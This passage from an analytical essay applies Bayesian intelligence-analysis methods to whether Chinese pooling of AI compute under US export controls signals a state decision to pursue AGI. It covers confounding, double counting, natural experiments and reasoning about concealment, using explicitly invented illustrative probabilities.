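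The calculation compares an AGI decision with no AGI decision, because Schweitzer limits the method to hypotheses that exclude each other. The AGI decision and the survival explanation can both be true, so comparing them would break that rule. The hypotheses also need a date. For example, Fisk considers in *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* whether the Soviet Union would try to destroy China's nuclear capabilities within a month in 1969. If the question is whether Beijing had made an AGI decision by December 2026, pooling from several years earlier should count for less, because governments change their minds.

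### Three causal roles for the restrictions

Zlotnick separates evidence that reflects a government's policy from evidence that may affect it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. The warnings might have deterred Moscow from sending missiles, but a careless analyst could have raised the odds of a shipment by reasoning only that Kennedy was more likely to give such warnings if missiles were on their way. American chip restrictions may likewise change Chinese policy, and how they change it affects what can be inferred from pooling.

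The restrictions may be a separate cause of pooling:

US restrictions → chip shortage → pooling

An AGI decision could also lead to pooling. The restrictions make pooling more likely without such a decision, but they don't change the prior chance of one. In this case, seeing pooling raises the estimated chance of a decision from 10% to 12.5%.

They may also be a common cause of pooling and of an AGI decision:

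pooling ← chip shortage ← US restrictions → AGI decision

This is confounding, where two things occur together because they share a cause. The restrictions might convince China's leaders that AGI is worth great sacrifices, while firms pool only to stay in business. Suppose that under the restrictions, the chance of an AGI decision is 20% and the chance of pooling is 70% whether or not leaders have made that decision. Of 1,000 such cases, leaders make the decision in 200. Firms pool in 140 of those and in 560 of the other 800, so the share of pooling cases with a decision is 140 out of 700, which is still 20%. An analyst who already knows about the restrictions therefore learns nothing more about the decision from pooling. A historian who compared years with and without restrictions would still find pooling and AGI decisions together, and might wrongly conclude that one led to the other.

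Finally, the restrictions may trigger a decision that leads to pooling:

US restrictions → AGI decision → pooling

If the chip shortage leads to pooling mainly by prompting China to start an AGI programme, firms would seldom pool compute without one. Suppose the prior probability of a programme is 20%, and the chance of pooling is 90% with a programme and 20% without. Seeing firms pool then raises the probability of a programme to 53%. *AI 2027* describes this sequence of events, so an analyst in the story would be badly mistaken to treat the export controls as proof that China had no AGI programme.

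The restrictions could push start-ups to rent compute, alarm the leadership, and lead it to gather chips for a chosen laboratory, all at the same time.

### Scarcity as a reason to centralise

Barath Harithas makes a similar prediction in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For a Chinese planner with too few chips, he argues, national totals matter less than what a single laboratory can use. He expects China to centralise compute in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones.

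Scarcity would give such a planner a reason to pool chips. Suppose a leading American laboratory has 300,000 chips and five Chinese laboratories have 60,000 each. No Chinese laboratory could match the American one unless it took the chips of the other four. If each already had 300,000, the planner would not need to choose one. The planner therefore gathers the chips because of the shortage, and gives them all to one laboratory in order to reach the frontier. This plan would leave the other four without compute, whereas survival pooling is meant to keep firms in business.

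Harithas also identifies officials who could help carry out such a plan. In 2023 the Communist Party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Ding also leads a semiconductor group that approves mergers and directs research money to companies. Beijing therefore has a channel for ordering consolidation, but it could use the same channel equally well to pursue self-reliance.

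The restrictions weaken pooling as evidence of an AGI decision, but they can offset some of the resulting drop in the estimate if they also make that decision more likely. Suppose they raise the prior from 10% to 20%. In 1,000 hypothetical cases, China has made the decision in 200 and pools in 180 of those. It also pools in 560 of the other 800. Seeing pooling therefore raises the estimate by only about four percentage points, from 20% to 24% (180 of 740). With a 10% prior, the estimate after seeing pooling would be 12.5%.

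We can check whether doubling the prior is reasonable by following Zlotnick's advice on causal evidence, which is to imagine even odds before the event and ask what the odds would be afterwards. Going from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25, which would move an even bet from 50% to 69%. Someone who thinks the restrictions would move an even bet only to 55% would raise the 10% to 12%, and pooling would then bring it to 15%.

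Doubling the prior could also count the restrictions twice. The 10% estimate rests largely on documents from 2025 and 2026, when China had been under chip controls for years, so those documents should already partly reflect the controls' effect on Chinese leaders' thinking. Doubling makes more sense for an analyst whose 10% estimate predates October 2022.

Harithas's prediction isn't evidence that Beijing has made the decision, because he assumes a planner who already wants a laboratory at the frontier. Events since then fit his prediction only partly. Several Chinese companies plan clusters of 100,000 chips or more, but they are mostly pursuing them separately, and Beijing has kept hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips out of the mainland. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, warns that constructing a detailed scenario makes an event seem more probable because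 it becomes easier to imagine. A reader of Harithas or *AI 2027* may therefore raise the prior without having learned anything about Beijing.

Harithas also expects China to conceal large clusters, perhaps at aluminium smelters or in industrial parks near hydroelectric dams, where their power use would attract little notice. That would make visible pooling less likely if there is a decision. If secrecy reduced the chance of visible pooling with a decision from 90% to 50%, and the chance without one stayed at 70%, then seeing pooling, for example in a press release about a joint cluster, would lower the estimated probability of a decision from 10% to about 7%.

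### Dismissing pooling because restrictions exist

Even after accounting for the restrictions, pooling is still weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 in the worked case. Ignoring it would mean treating the ratio as exactly 1. The difference hardly matters for a single event, but five independent events with that ratio would raise the estimate from 10% to 28%.

People tend to underestimate how quickly independent evidence adds up. *Theorem for Prediction* describes an experiment in which subjects judged a series of events that bore on war or peace. The likelihood ratios they gave implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, but their final estimates were typically about 2 to 1.

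Analysts can also fit each new piece of evidence to a convenient explanation. Zlotnick imagines a large country that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops to the border. Analysts who believe the large country only wants to apply pressure will find the troop movements almost as likely without an invasion as with one, so they barely change their estimate of the chance of invasion. If the invasion follows, the same movements look like an obvious warning. The chip shortage could affect analysts of China in the same way, since it can explain a lease, then a joint cluster, then a merger. To avoid this, they should decide in advance what the shortage would not explain.

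### Counting one shortage several times

It would be a mistake to count several reports of the same shortage as independent signs of an AGI decision. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes how DeepSeek limited non-paying customers' daily use in November and cut off their long conversations to save compute. The same month, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, partly because of export controls. Chen described closer cooperation between Chinese chipmakers and model developers as Washington widened its restrictions, and noted that Nvidia's outlook for the next quarter assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China.

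None of these reports shows anyone combining chips. They are mostly evidence of the shortage, which makes pooling more likely even without an AGI decision. An analyst who counted them as warning signs would therefore move the estimate in the wrong direction.

A simpler error is to count several reports of one deal as separate evidence. The reports of Tencent's lease from Oracle all go back to one newspaper story. If an analyst ignored the shortage, used the ratio of 4.5 and counted three articles about the lease as three independent signs, the estimate would rise from 10% to 91%. Counting the lease once would raise the estimate to only 33%, or to 12.5% after allowing for the shortage. Analysts could make the same mistake with the reported 2 trillion yuan plan. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) repeated the $295 billion figure eight days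 after Bloomberg reported it.

In Schweitzer's CIA project, analysts who thought two items of evidence overlapped could rate only one of them. That rule is harder to apply to separate deals, because ten leases with ten different suppliers are ten real events. But if one shortage caused them all, the tenth adds little evidence beyond the first. *Phantom Evidence* (2026), which is about false positives that generative AI produces in science, makes the same point about correlated results. They count as only a smaller "effective" number of independent results, and beyond some point further cases add almost nothing.

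A standard statistical formula gives a rough estimate of the effect. If *n* items have an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent items. Ten leases with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent leases, and no number of such leases would be worth more than two. With the ratio from the worked case, ten independent leases would raise a 10% probability to 58%, while ten with a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to about 15%.

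An analyst can also apply the discount for the shortage twice. The 70% is meant to cover every reason for pooling without an AGI decision, including subsidies, lack of money and Beijing's own import policy. Settling on 70% and then giving pooling less weight because of subsidies counts the subsidies twice.

### Why the discount differs for sharing, renting and merging

A single figure for all pooling hides large differences between forms of pooling. Renting is common even where chips are freely on sale. In May 2026 the American developer Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from SpaceX, the owner of its competitor xAI. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) attributes the deal to a severe lack of compute. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualized basis. No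 export control stopped it from buying chips. Because developers rent so readily, the 20% in the worked case can only apply to less routine forms of pooling.

The shortage explains the sharing of idle, weaker machines much better than the sharing of leading developers' best chips. In November 2026 Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told an industry conference that China had both a surplus and a shortage of computing power (Yicai Global, *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, 2026). *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) found that the shortage was in advanced capacity, while some weaker machines sat underused because of incompatible software and poor coordination.

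Mergers between leading developers depend more on money than on chips, and several Chinese developers have raised money on their own. StepFun and Moonshot raised a combined $4.5 billion within three days and chose incompatible strategies the same week, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Fork*. MiniMax had an adjusted net loss of $250 million on revenue of $79 million in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), but still listed in Hong Kong by itself. American experience offers little guidance on mergers between rivals. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, but Elon Musk led both companies.

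The probabilities below are also invented, but they reflect these differences. The last two columns show what a 10% prior would become after an analyst saw each event.

| Event | Chance with an AGI decision | Chance without one, no US restrictions | Chance without one, under restrictions | Estimate, no US restrictions | Estimate under restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers rent from a common provider | 95% | 80% | 95% | 12% | 10% |
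| Leading rivals share their best chips | 45% | 5% | 15% | 50% | 25% |
| Two solvent leading developers merge | 30% | 4% | 6% | 45% | 36% |

The chip shortage removes what little value renting had as evidence. Sharing loses the most value, because firms that lack chips have a direct reason to share them. A merger of solvent leaders keeps most of its value, since firms that can raise money separately would rarely give up their independence over chips alone. If firms could no longer raise money, the 6% would rise and a merger would become much easier to explain.

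The absence of such a merger is also evidence, but weaker. On these figures, no merger would occur in 70% of cases with an AGI decision and 94% of cases without one. The lack of any publicly known merger between leading Chinese developers would therefore lower a 10% estimate of the probability of an AGI decision to about 8%.

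## Observations that would separate the two explanations

The terms on which firms pool chips can distinguish a chip shortage from an AGI decision much better than the fact that they pool. A company that pools to survive needs something in return for its chips, while a government that gathers chips for AGI needs them under one management, whether or not their owners gain. Ordinary industrial policy is a third possibility, and it has its own column below because an analyst could easily mistake a subsidised public cluster for an AGI programme.

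| Observation | Survival explanation | Industrial policy | AGI decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the pooled compute | Whoever pays or contributes chips | Many users, especially in favoured regions and industries | One laboratory or a small chosen group |
| Whether owners consent and are paid | They agree and earn rent or a share of the cluster | They mostly agree, often because of subsidies | Some hand over chips under orders, perhaps below the market price |
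| Whether firms with enough chips also join | No, except to rent out idle machines | Some do, if the subsidy is large enough | Yes, because they have the best chips |
| Whether rival training runs continue | Yes, though perhaps more slowly | Yes | Many shrink or stop |
| What the compute is used for | Products and the next commercial models | Factories, public services, work for domestic chipmakers | Frontier training and experiments, ahead of products |
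| Whether staff and results become secret | No more than business requires | No, officials advertise the results | Probably, at least for the best work |

Each entry is a tendency, and a real case may match different columns in different rows.

### Recipients, payment and well-supplied firms

Under the survival explanation, only paying customers get access, because a company short of compute has none to give away. Officials in charge of an industrial policy get credit for the number of firms, cities and domestic suppliers they help, so they spread access widely. An AGI programme would concentrate its chips, because 100,000 chips divided among fifty tenants can't train one very large model.

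Tenders, company accounts and developers' technical papers sometimes identify the tenants, but the named customer may be only an intermediary. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to coverage of one example. According to the New York Times, a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba. A single dominant tenant doesn't prove that the state is involved, since ByteDance fills whole sites by paying for them.

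Payment separates the two explanations because a company pooling chips to survive would not do so at a loss. At $2 per chip per hour, a company that gave up 20,000 chips for a year would forgo about $350 million in rent. If it got nothing in return, its accounts would show the cost of the chips with no matching income or products. But the company might be compensated with cheap electricity, state contracts or more lenient regulation, none of which would appear as rent. A rich government could also pay the full market price for chips used in an AGI programme. Fair payment is therefore weak evidence against such a programme, while a large transfer with no visible return is fairly strong evidence for one.

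Consent is harder to observe, because Chinese companies may agree to requests they don't feel able to refuse, though they do sometimes resist. Asia Society reports that central and local governments are seeking shares in AI start-ups, and that firms planning to expand abroad often object because state ownership would hurt them there. It also reports that DeepSeek is already partly state-owned. If DeepSeek's chips ever went to another laboratory, the state might have arranged the transfer as a shareholder, in which case there would be no order for outsiders to discover.

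One useful observation would be whether a firm with enough chips joins a joint cluster. It would gain little beyond the rent on its idle machines, but the planners of an AGI programme would want it more than any other firm. Such a developer is hard to find in China. ByteDance is one of the country's biggest chip buyers, but its Doubao chatbot has more than 200 million daily users, and Huxiu reports that serving them has taken compute away from training. In July 2026, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after releasing its K3 model because its machines were close to their limit.

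Analysts should assess whether a firm had enough compute before pooling began. It did if it was renting out spare capacity, but not if it was turning away customers or postponing models. Even a well-supplied firm might join a pool for commercial reasons, such as winning a share in a promising laboratory, so evidence about supply is most useful when combined with the terms of the deal.

### Rival models, uses and secrecy

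Companies that share or rent machines to survive want to keep training their own models. A state running an AGI programme has a reason to stop them, because every rival run occupies chips that its chosen laboratory could use. Mergers and joint laboratories also end duplicate runs without state involvement, so a cancelled run is the strongest evidence of such a programme when the companies remain separate and the one that cancelled still has money.

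Counting new large models trained from scratch is a better way to separate the two explanations than counting all model releases, though even these models can stop appearing for reasons unrelated to compute. On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, was due the same month and did not appear. The Business Times attributes the delay partly to American developers' safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. A count of releases would not have shown the delay, and someone who noticed it might have blamed a chip shortage or a government order.

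The number of developers does not clearly separate the two explanations either. Asia Society notes that the World Artificial Intelligence Conference displayed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026, but competition could have caused that drop without intervention by Beijing.

The use of the compute would be evidence of the motive for pooling it. A firm under financial pressure needs revenue, so it will devote much of its capacity to paying customers and to training models they want. Planners pursuing an industrial policy would favour factories, hospitals and tests of domestic chips. If AGI were the priority, research would take chips from all of these uses. The clearest sign would be displacement, such as internet companies having to run their recommendation systems on older machines while a laboratory took the new ones.

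Outsiders can infer some uses from the type of chip, the network equipment and the operator's tenders, but they could mistake DeepSeek's planned inference site, for instance, for a training cluster. They could also make the opposite error, because an AGI laboratory runs finished models too, to produce training data and test ideas. A developer may also see a commercial model as a step towards AGI. Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work", according to Asia Society, and companies would pay for that.

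A struggling developer that kept its work secret would lose customers and investors, and officials would have no success to advertise. The leaders of an AGI programme might accept those losses to keep the results from foreign rivals. In ChinaTalk's fictional account of a state takeover, researchers undergo vetting and surrender their passports, while the internet regulator recruits stars from other laboratories for "national development consultation". The favoured company continues to release consumer models, so it still looks normal from outside.

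Analysts could watch for well-known researchers who stop publishing, travelling or appearing at conferences. They would need to compare these researchers with colleagues at other firms, because people leave research and companies stop publishing for many reasons. Laboratory leaders told an Asia Society contributor, for example, that Alibaba's reluctance to release some models was a business decision. US restrictions also encourage secrecy about smuggled chips and disputed overseas leases.

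### Changes in US rules as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event that affects some firms more than others for reasons those firms don't control. Changes in US rules can serve as natural experiments because Washington decides when they happen. The November 2026 rule on remote access is especially useful because it affects developers in proportion to their use of rented chips abroad. It avoids one weakness of the Entity List, which is that officials choose companies for the list because of their ties to the Chinese state. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop any company from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

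The survival explanation predicts that the developers who relied most on overseas leases will shift most to rented capacity in China. Suppose three developers did 80%, 40% and none of their training abroad. If the share of their training on rented machines in China rises by 40, 20 and 0 percentage points over the next year, the shift is proportional to their exposure to the rule. If it rises by 40, 35 and 30 points, something other than the rule is causing the shift at the developer that did no training abroad. The cause could be a central AGI programme, which would draw in firms that the rule barely affected.

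Moonshot and DeepSeek are near opposite ends of this scale. Moonshot has searched for chips around the world and signed a lease worth about $150 million for Nvidia B300s in Indonesia, reportedly to train its next model, K4, from 2027. DeepSeek has kept its main training in China, according to Huxiu, and has done later-stage training of its V4-Pro model on about 1,000 Huawei chips. If the survival explanation is right, Moonshot will look for Chinese capacity much harder than DeepSeek does. An order that sent both companies' chips to the same laboratory would fit an AGI programme better.

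The comparison has flaws. Moonshot and DeepSeek chose how exposed they were to the rule, and they differ in other ways, including DeepSeek's state shareholders and its long collaboration with Huawei. The rule also affects DeepSeek indirectly. Developers who move their computing back to China will compete with it for domestic chips, and the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, adds that TSMC has suspended some of those designers' advanced orders. If DeepSeek rents more capacity next year, it could be because Huawei is late with its order.

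It is also unclear when the experiment began. By 3 November Nvidia's sales staff were telling cloud companies abroad that at least 51% of the capacity in new contracts had to go to customers outside China. On 4 November, according to Huxiu, Oracle withdrew from its 100,000-chip lease with Tencent because US officials objected. Other Chinese firms hurried to reserve chips before they lost access. *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a report, based on three unnamed people, that some firms had approached overseas data centres and that a major Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do so. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reports that Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe at about the same time.

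A comparison that starts on 18 November would therefore begin in the middle of a rush, so September or early October is a better baseline. The full effect can't appear before the grace period for existing customers ends on 17 February 2027.

#### The first weeks

The earliest evidence fits a shortage better than a central programme. Moonshot cancelled its Indonesian lease the week Washington announced the rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. No Chinese replacement had become public by early December. If Moonshot loses all its overseas compute, it expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more, so it may respond to the rule partly by releasing major models less often.

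Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and services to Chinese suppliers. Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips, may move up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. But they are not moving towards a common pool. Tencent may spend more with Enflame, a chipmaker it backs; Alibaba with T-Head, its chip unit; and ByteDance on chips of its own design. ByteDance will also keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon, and AsiaOne's sources expect Huawei to remain Tencent's largest domestic supplier.

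If officials were gathering compute for one programme, they would have reason to interrupt this, because three separate families of chips are harder to combine into one cluster. No public report shows that they have tried. But the companies haven't settled the amounts and are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

Investment may also fall. Three of AsiaOne's sources expect Chinese cloud providers to slow their total spending on AI, and Eddie Wu of Alibaba said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) also reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion. If Beijing had put AGI first, it would have a strong reason to make up the shortfall with public money, but it has had only about two weeks, and governments rarely budget that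 fast.

Prices abroad give a little more support to the survival explanation. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the hourly price of a B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and 24 November. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) describes Chinese tenants as dominating the market, so prices would be expected to fall if they were leaving. New supply could also have lowered the price.

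A slow return of computing work to China would be only weak evidence against the survival explanation, because China lacks the machines to replace those that Chinese companies use abroad. Huxiu reports an estimate by the American think tank IFP that these companies could use about a million H100-equivalents through remote access by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in South-East Asia. Replacing them all would take about twelve sites the size that Huawei's Horinger site was in August. Who gets the existing domestic capacity, and on what terms, will be more useful evidence.

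#### Why easing is a poor test

Relaxing US rules would test the shortage explanation less reliably than tightening them. A tighter rule takes chips away whatever Beijing does, but a looser one only lets Chinese firms buy chips if Beijing agrees. If Washington relaxed its rules and Beijing blocked the purchases, firms might keep pooling because they were still short of chips.

Suppose Washington licenses 600,000 chips and Beijing admits 60,000. The shortage would appear to be over in a test based on licences, but firms would have received only a tenth of the licensed chips and would still have nearly the same reason to pool. Continued pooling would therefore be almost no evidence for the AGI explanation. The easing of January 2026 went much like this.

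An analyst should measure chip deliveries. Even a large increase would take time to show its effects, because firms sign leases for several years and adapt their software to the chips they have. A fair test of eased export controls therefore requires both governments to allow the chips into China, and enough time for existing contracts to expire. If solvent firms then renewed a joint cluster that no longer saved them money or time, the renewal would count against the survival explanation. Subsidies could still explain it, so the analyst would have to rule them out before inferring anything about AGI.

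### Four hypothetical cases

The cases below are invented, as are the probabilities, but they show how the rows of the table work together.

**Five laboratories rent one Huawei cluster at the market price.** The compute goes to whoever pays, and the laboratories continue their rival training programmes. This fits the survival explanation on every point that outsiders could check. It might even count slightly against a government decision to pursue AGI, because a government with such a programme would probably want the cluster for one laboratory. If the arrangement is 30% likely with a decision and 40% likely without one, a 10% estimate that the decision was made falls to about 8%.

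How Huawei allocates time when the cluster is full would be more informative than the lease itself. If it allocates time by price or order of booking, the arrangement has not changed. If officials instruct it to put one laboratory ahead of the other four, the cluster has begun to work like a national programme, even though all five are still on the contract.

If a ministry ordered a well-supplied firm to give its chips to one laboratory, the survival explanation couldn't account for the firm's behaviour, since the firm had enough chips and received nothing in return. Industrial policy would also be a poor explanation, because it usually gives planners reason to help many users. Such an order could be ten times more likely if the state had decided to pursue AGI than if it had not.

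In the earlier calculation, observing pooling under US restrictions raised the estimated probability of an AGI decision from 10% to 12.5%, or 90 of 720 cases. If a ministry issued such an order in 20% of those 90 cases and in 2% of the other 630, there would be about 31 orders, 18 of them in cases with an AGI decision. Observing an order would therefore raise the estimate from 12.5% to about 59%, or from odds of 1 to 7 to odds of 10 to 7.

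Multiplying the odds like this assumes that, among cases with an AGI decision, the order is equally common whether or not firms pool, and that the same is true among cases without a decision. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the 20% and the 2% for cases where firms already pool.

Double counting is the easiest way to break the assumption. If the order is itself the pooling that raised the estimate to 12.5%, the analyst should apply the factor of ten to the earlier 10% instead, which gives 53%. A worse mistake would be to count the order and the well-supplied firm's cancelled training run as separate observations, each with a ratio of ten. That would raise the estimate to 93%, even though the firm cancelled the run only because it had lost its chips.

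The factor of ten could also be too high, because a government might seize chips for a cyberweapon, as in ChinaTalk's scenario, or for a military project unrelated to AGI. If such reasons raise the 2% to 5%, the ratio falls to four and the estimate to 36%. It also matters whether the order came from the top leadership or from one ministry acting for its own purposes. A decision by the leadership should leave traces in several ministries' budgets.

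**Two chipmakers on the Entity List merge.** The merger would combine engineers and chip designs, but not compute for training models, so an analyst who started at 10% should stay there. US restrictions also help explain such a merger. TSMC is steering Chinese designers towards older manufacturing processes, so more of them will compete for SMIC's limited capacity. Two designers that merge can use their scarce factory time on the better product alone.

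This judgement could change if the merged company cancelled commercial orders and delivered its best chips to a single laboratory for a year. Those deliveries would be evidence about AGI, but the merger itself would still have been no evidence of where the chips would go.

All three explanations predict something like **a state rescue of one laboratory after new US rules**. The rules could leave a laboratory without compute, its investors could leave, and a local government could step in to protect jobs and the city's reputation. National officials could also rescue a famous company, as they might a carmaker. Investors already expect this for DeepSeek, whose valuation Asia Society attributes partly to the belief that the state will back it.

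But the new rules might also convince China's leaders that they need their own AGI, and the rescue would then be the start of an AGI programme. The timing can't separate these possibilities, because the rescue would come shortly after the rules in either case. If a rescue is 40% likely with an AGI decision and 20% likely without one, seeing a rescue would raise a 10% estimate that leaders had made that decision to 18%.

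The conditions of the rescue would help more. A loan or cheap time in a half-empty public data centre would suggest that the state wanted the company to survive, as would similar help for its competitors. If the state gave the company its rivals' chips, told it to stop selling products and took control of its research, the rescue would resemble the ministry's order and deserve similar weight. Analysts should decide which conditions would count as evidence for each explanation before a rescue happens.

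### Concealment

A secret AGI programme would try to hide most of the evidence listed in the table. Satellite images would help little with any of the six rows, because they can't show who rents the machines, whether the owners agreed, what the owners were paid or which model is training. A ministry could also take over an existing commercial data centre without changing how it looks from above.

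Images are more useful for setting limits on how much compute a site could hold. At the ratio of power to compute that Epoch AI estimated for Horinger, 100,000 H100-equivalents need about 210 megawatts. A suspected site with a supply of only 20 megawatts can't be running a cluster of that size. This inference depends on good information about the power supply, and underground construction or a generator inside a building would make it less reliable.

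Irene Zhang argues in ChinaTalk that the current AI boom makes a secret system easier to hide, since it could run among the many companies that train and use AI. She thinks the people would be harder to hide, because China has few leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. The state may hesitate to bring researchers with foreign ties into secret work.

The shortage would also make a secret diversion of chips harder to detect. If officials sent 100,000 Huawei chips to a secret site, other customers would wait longer, and they would probably blame US restrictions or Huawei's factories. An analyst who compared Huawei's output with its known deliveries might notice a gap, but both figures are so uncertain that a gap of 100,000 chips could be an ordinary estimation error.

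Concealment is a problem for reasoning when an analyst uses it to explain a lack of evidence. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a military complex in south-west Beijing could hide an AGI data centre. The site covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Its military purpose would justify heavy security, and a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

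These points show that the site could house such a data centre, but they don't make it likely, because a command centre would also need space, guards and tunnels. Webster presents the idea as a possibility and acknowledges that he found no public evidence of large AI facilities there. He adds that a government committed to a covert programme would try to conceal any evidence. That is true, but if a reader takes the missing evidence as support, no observation could count against the hypothesis, since a visible cooling plant and an empty field would both support it.

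A search that finds nothing can't raise the probability that a hidden programme exists. If finding traces would raise the estimate, finding nothing must lower it, at least a little. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a programme exists at a certain site. If it does, a search has a 40% chance of finding traces despite the concealment. If it doesn't, the search has a 5% chance of finding something that looks like a trace. Finding traces would raise the estimate to 47%, and finding nothing would lower it to about 7%. If the concealment were perfect, the search would be equally likely to find something whether or not the programme existed, and the estimate would stay at 10% whatever the result.

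Silence is informative when it follows a record of visible activity. If twenty researchers who published every year all stop in the same month, an analyst can ask how often that happens without a secret programme. The same applies if a company that has always advertised its clusters suddenly stops. Beijing Military City has no earlier record as an AI site, so this comparison isn't possible there.

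The hypothesis about the complex would be testable only if its supporters named traces that the state would struggle to hide and a date by which they should appear. For a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, these could include a power supply of about 200 megawatts beyond what the command centre needs, large deliveries of network and cooling equipment, and a group of experienced engineers who had left their previous jobs. If a competent search found none of these by that date, the supporters would have to lower their estimate. If they instead took the lack of evidence as a sign of successful concealment and raised their estimate, no further search could change their minds.
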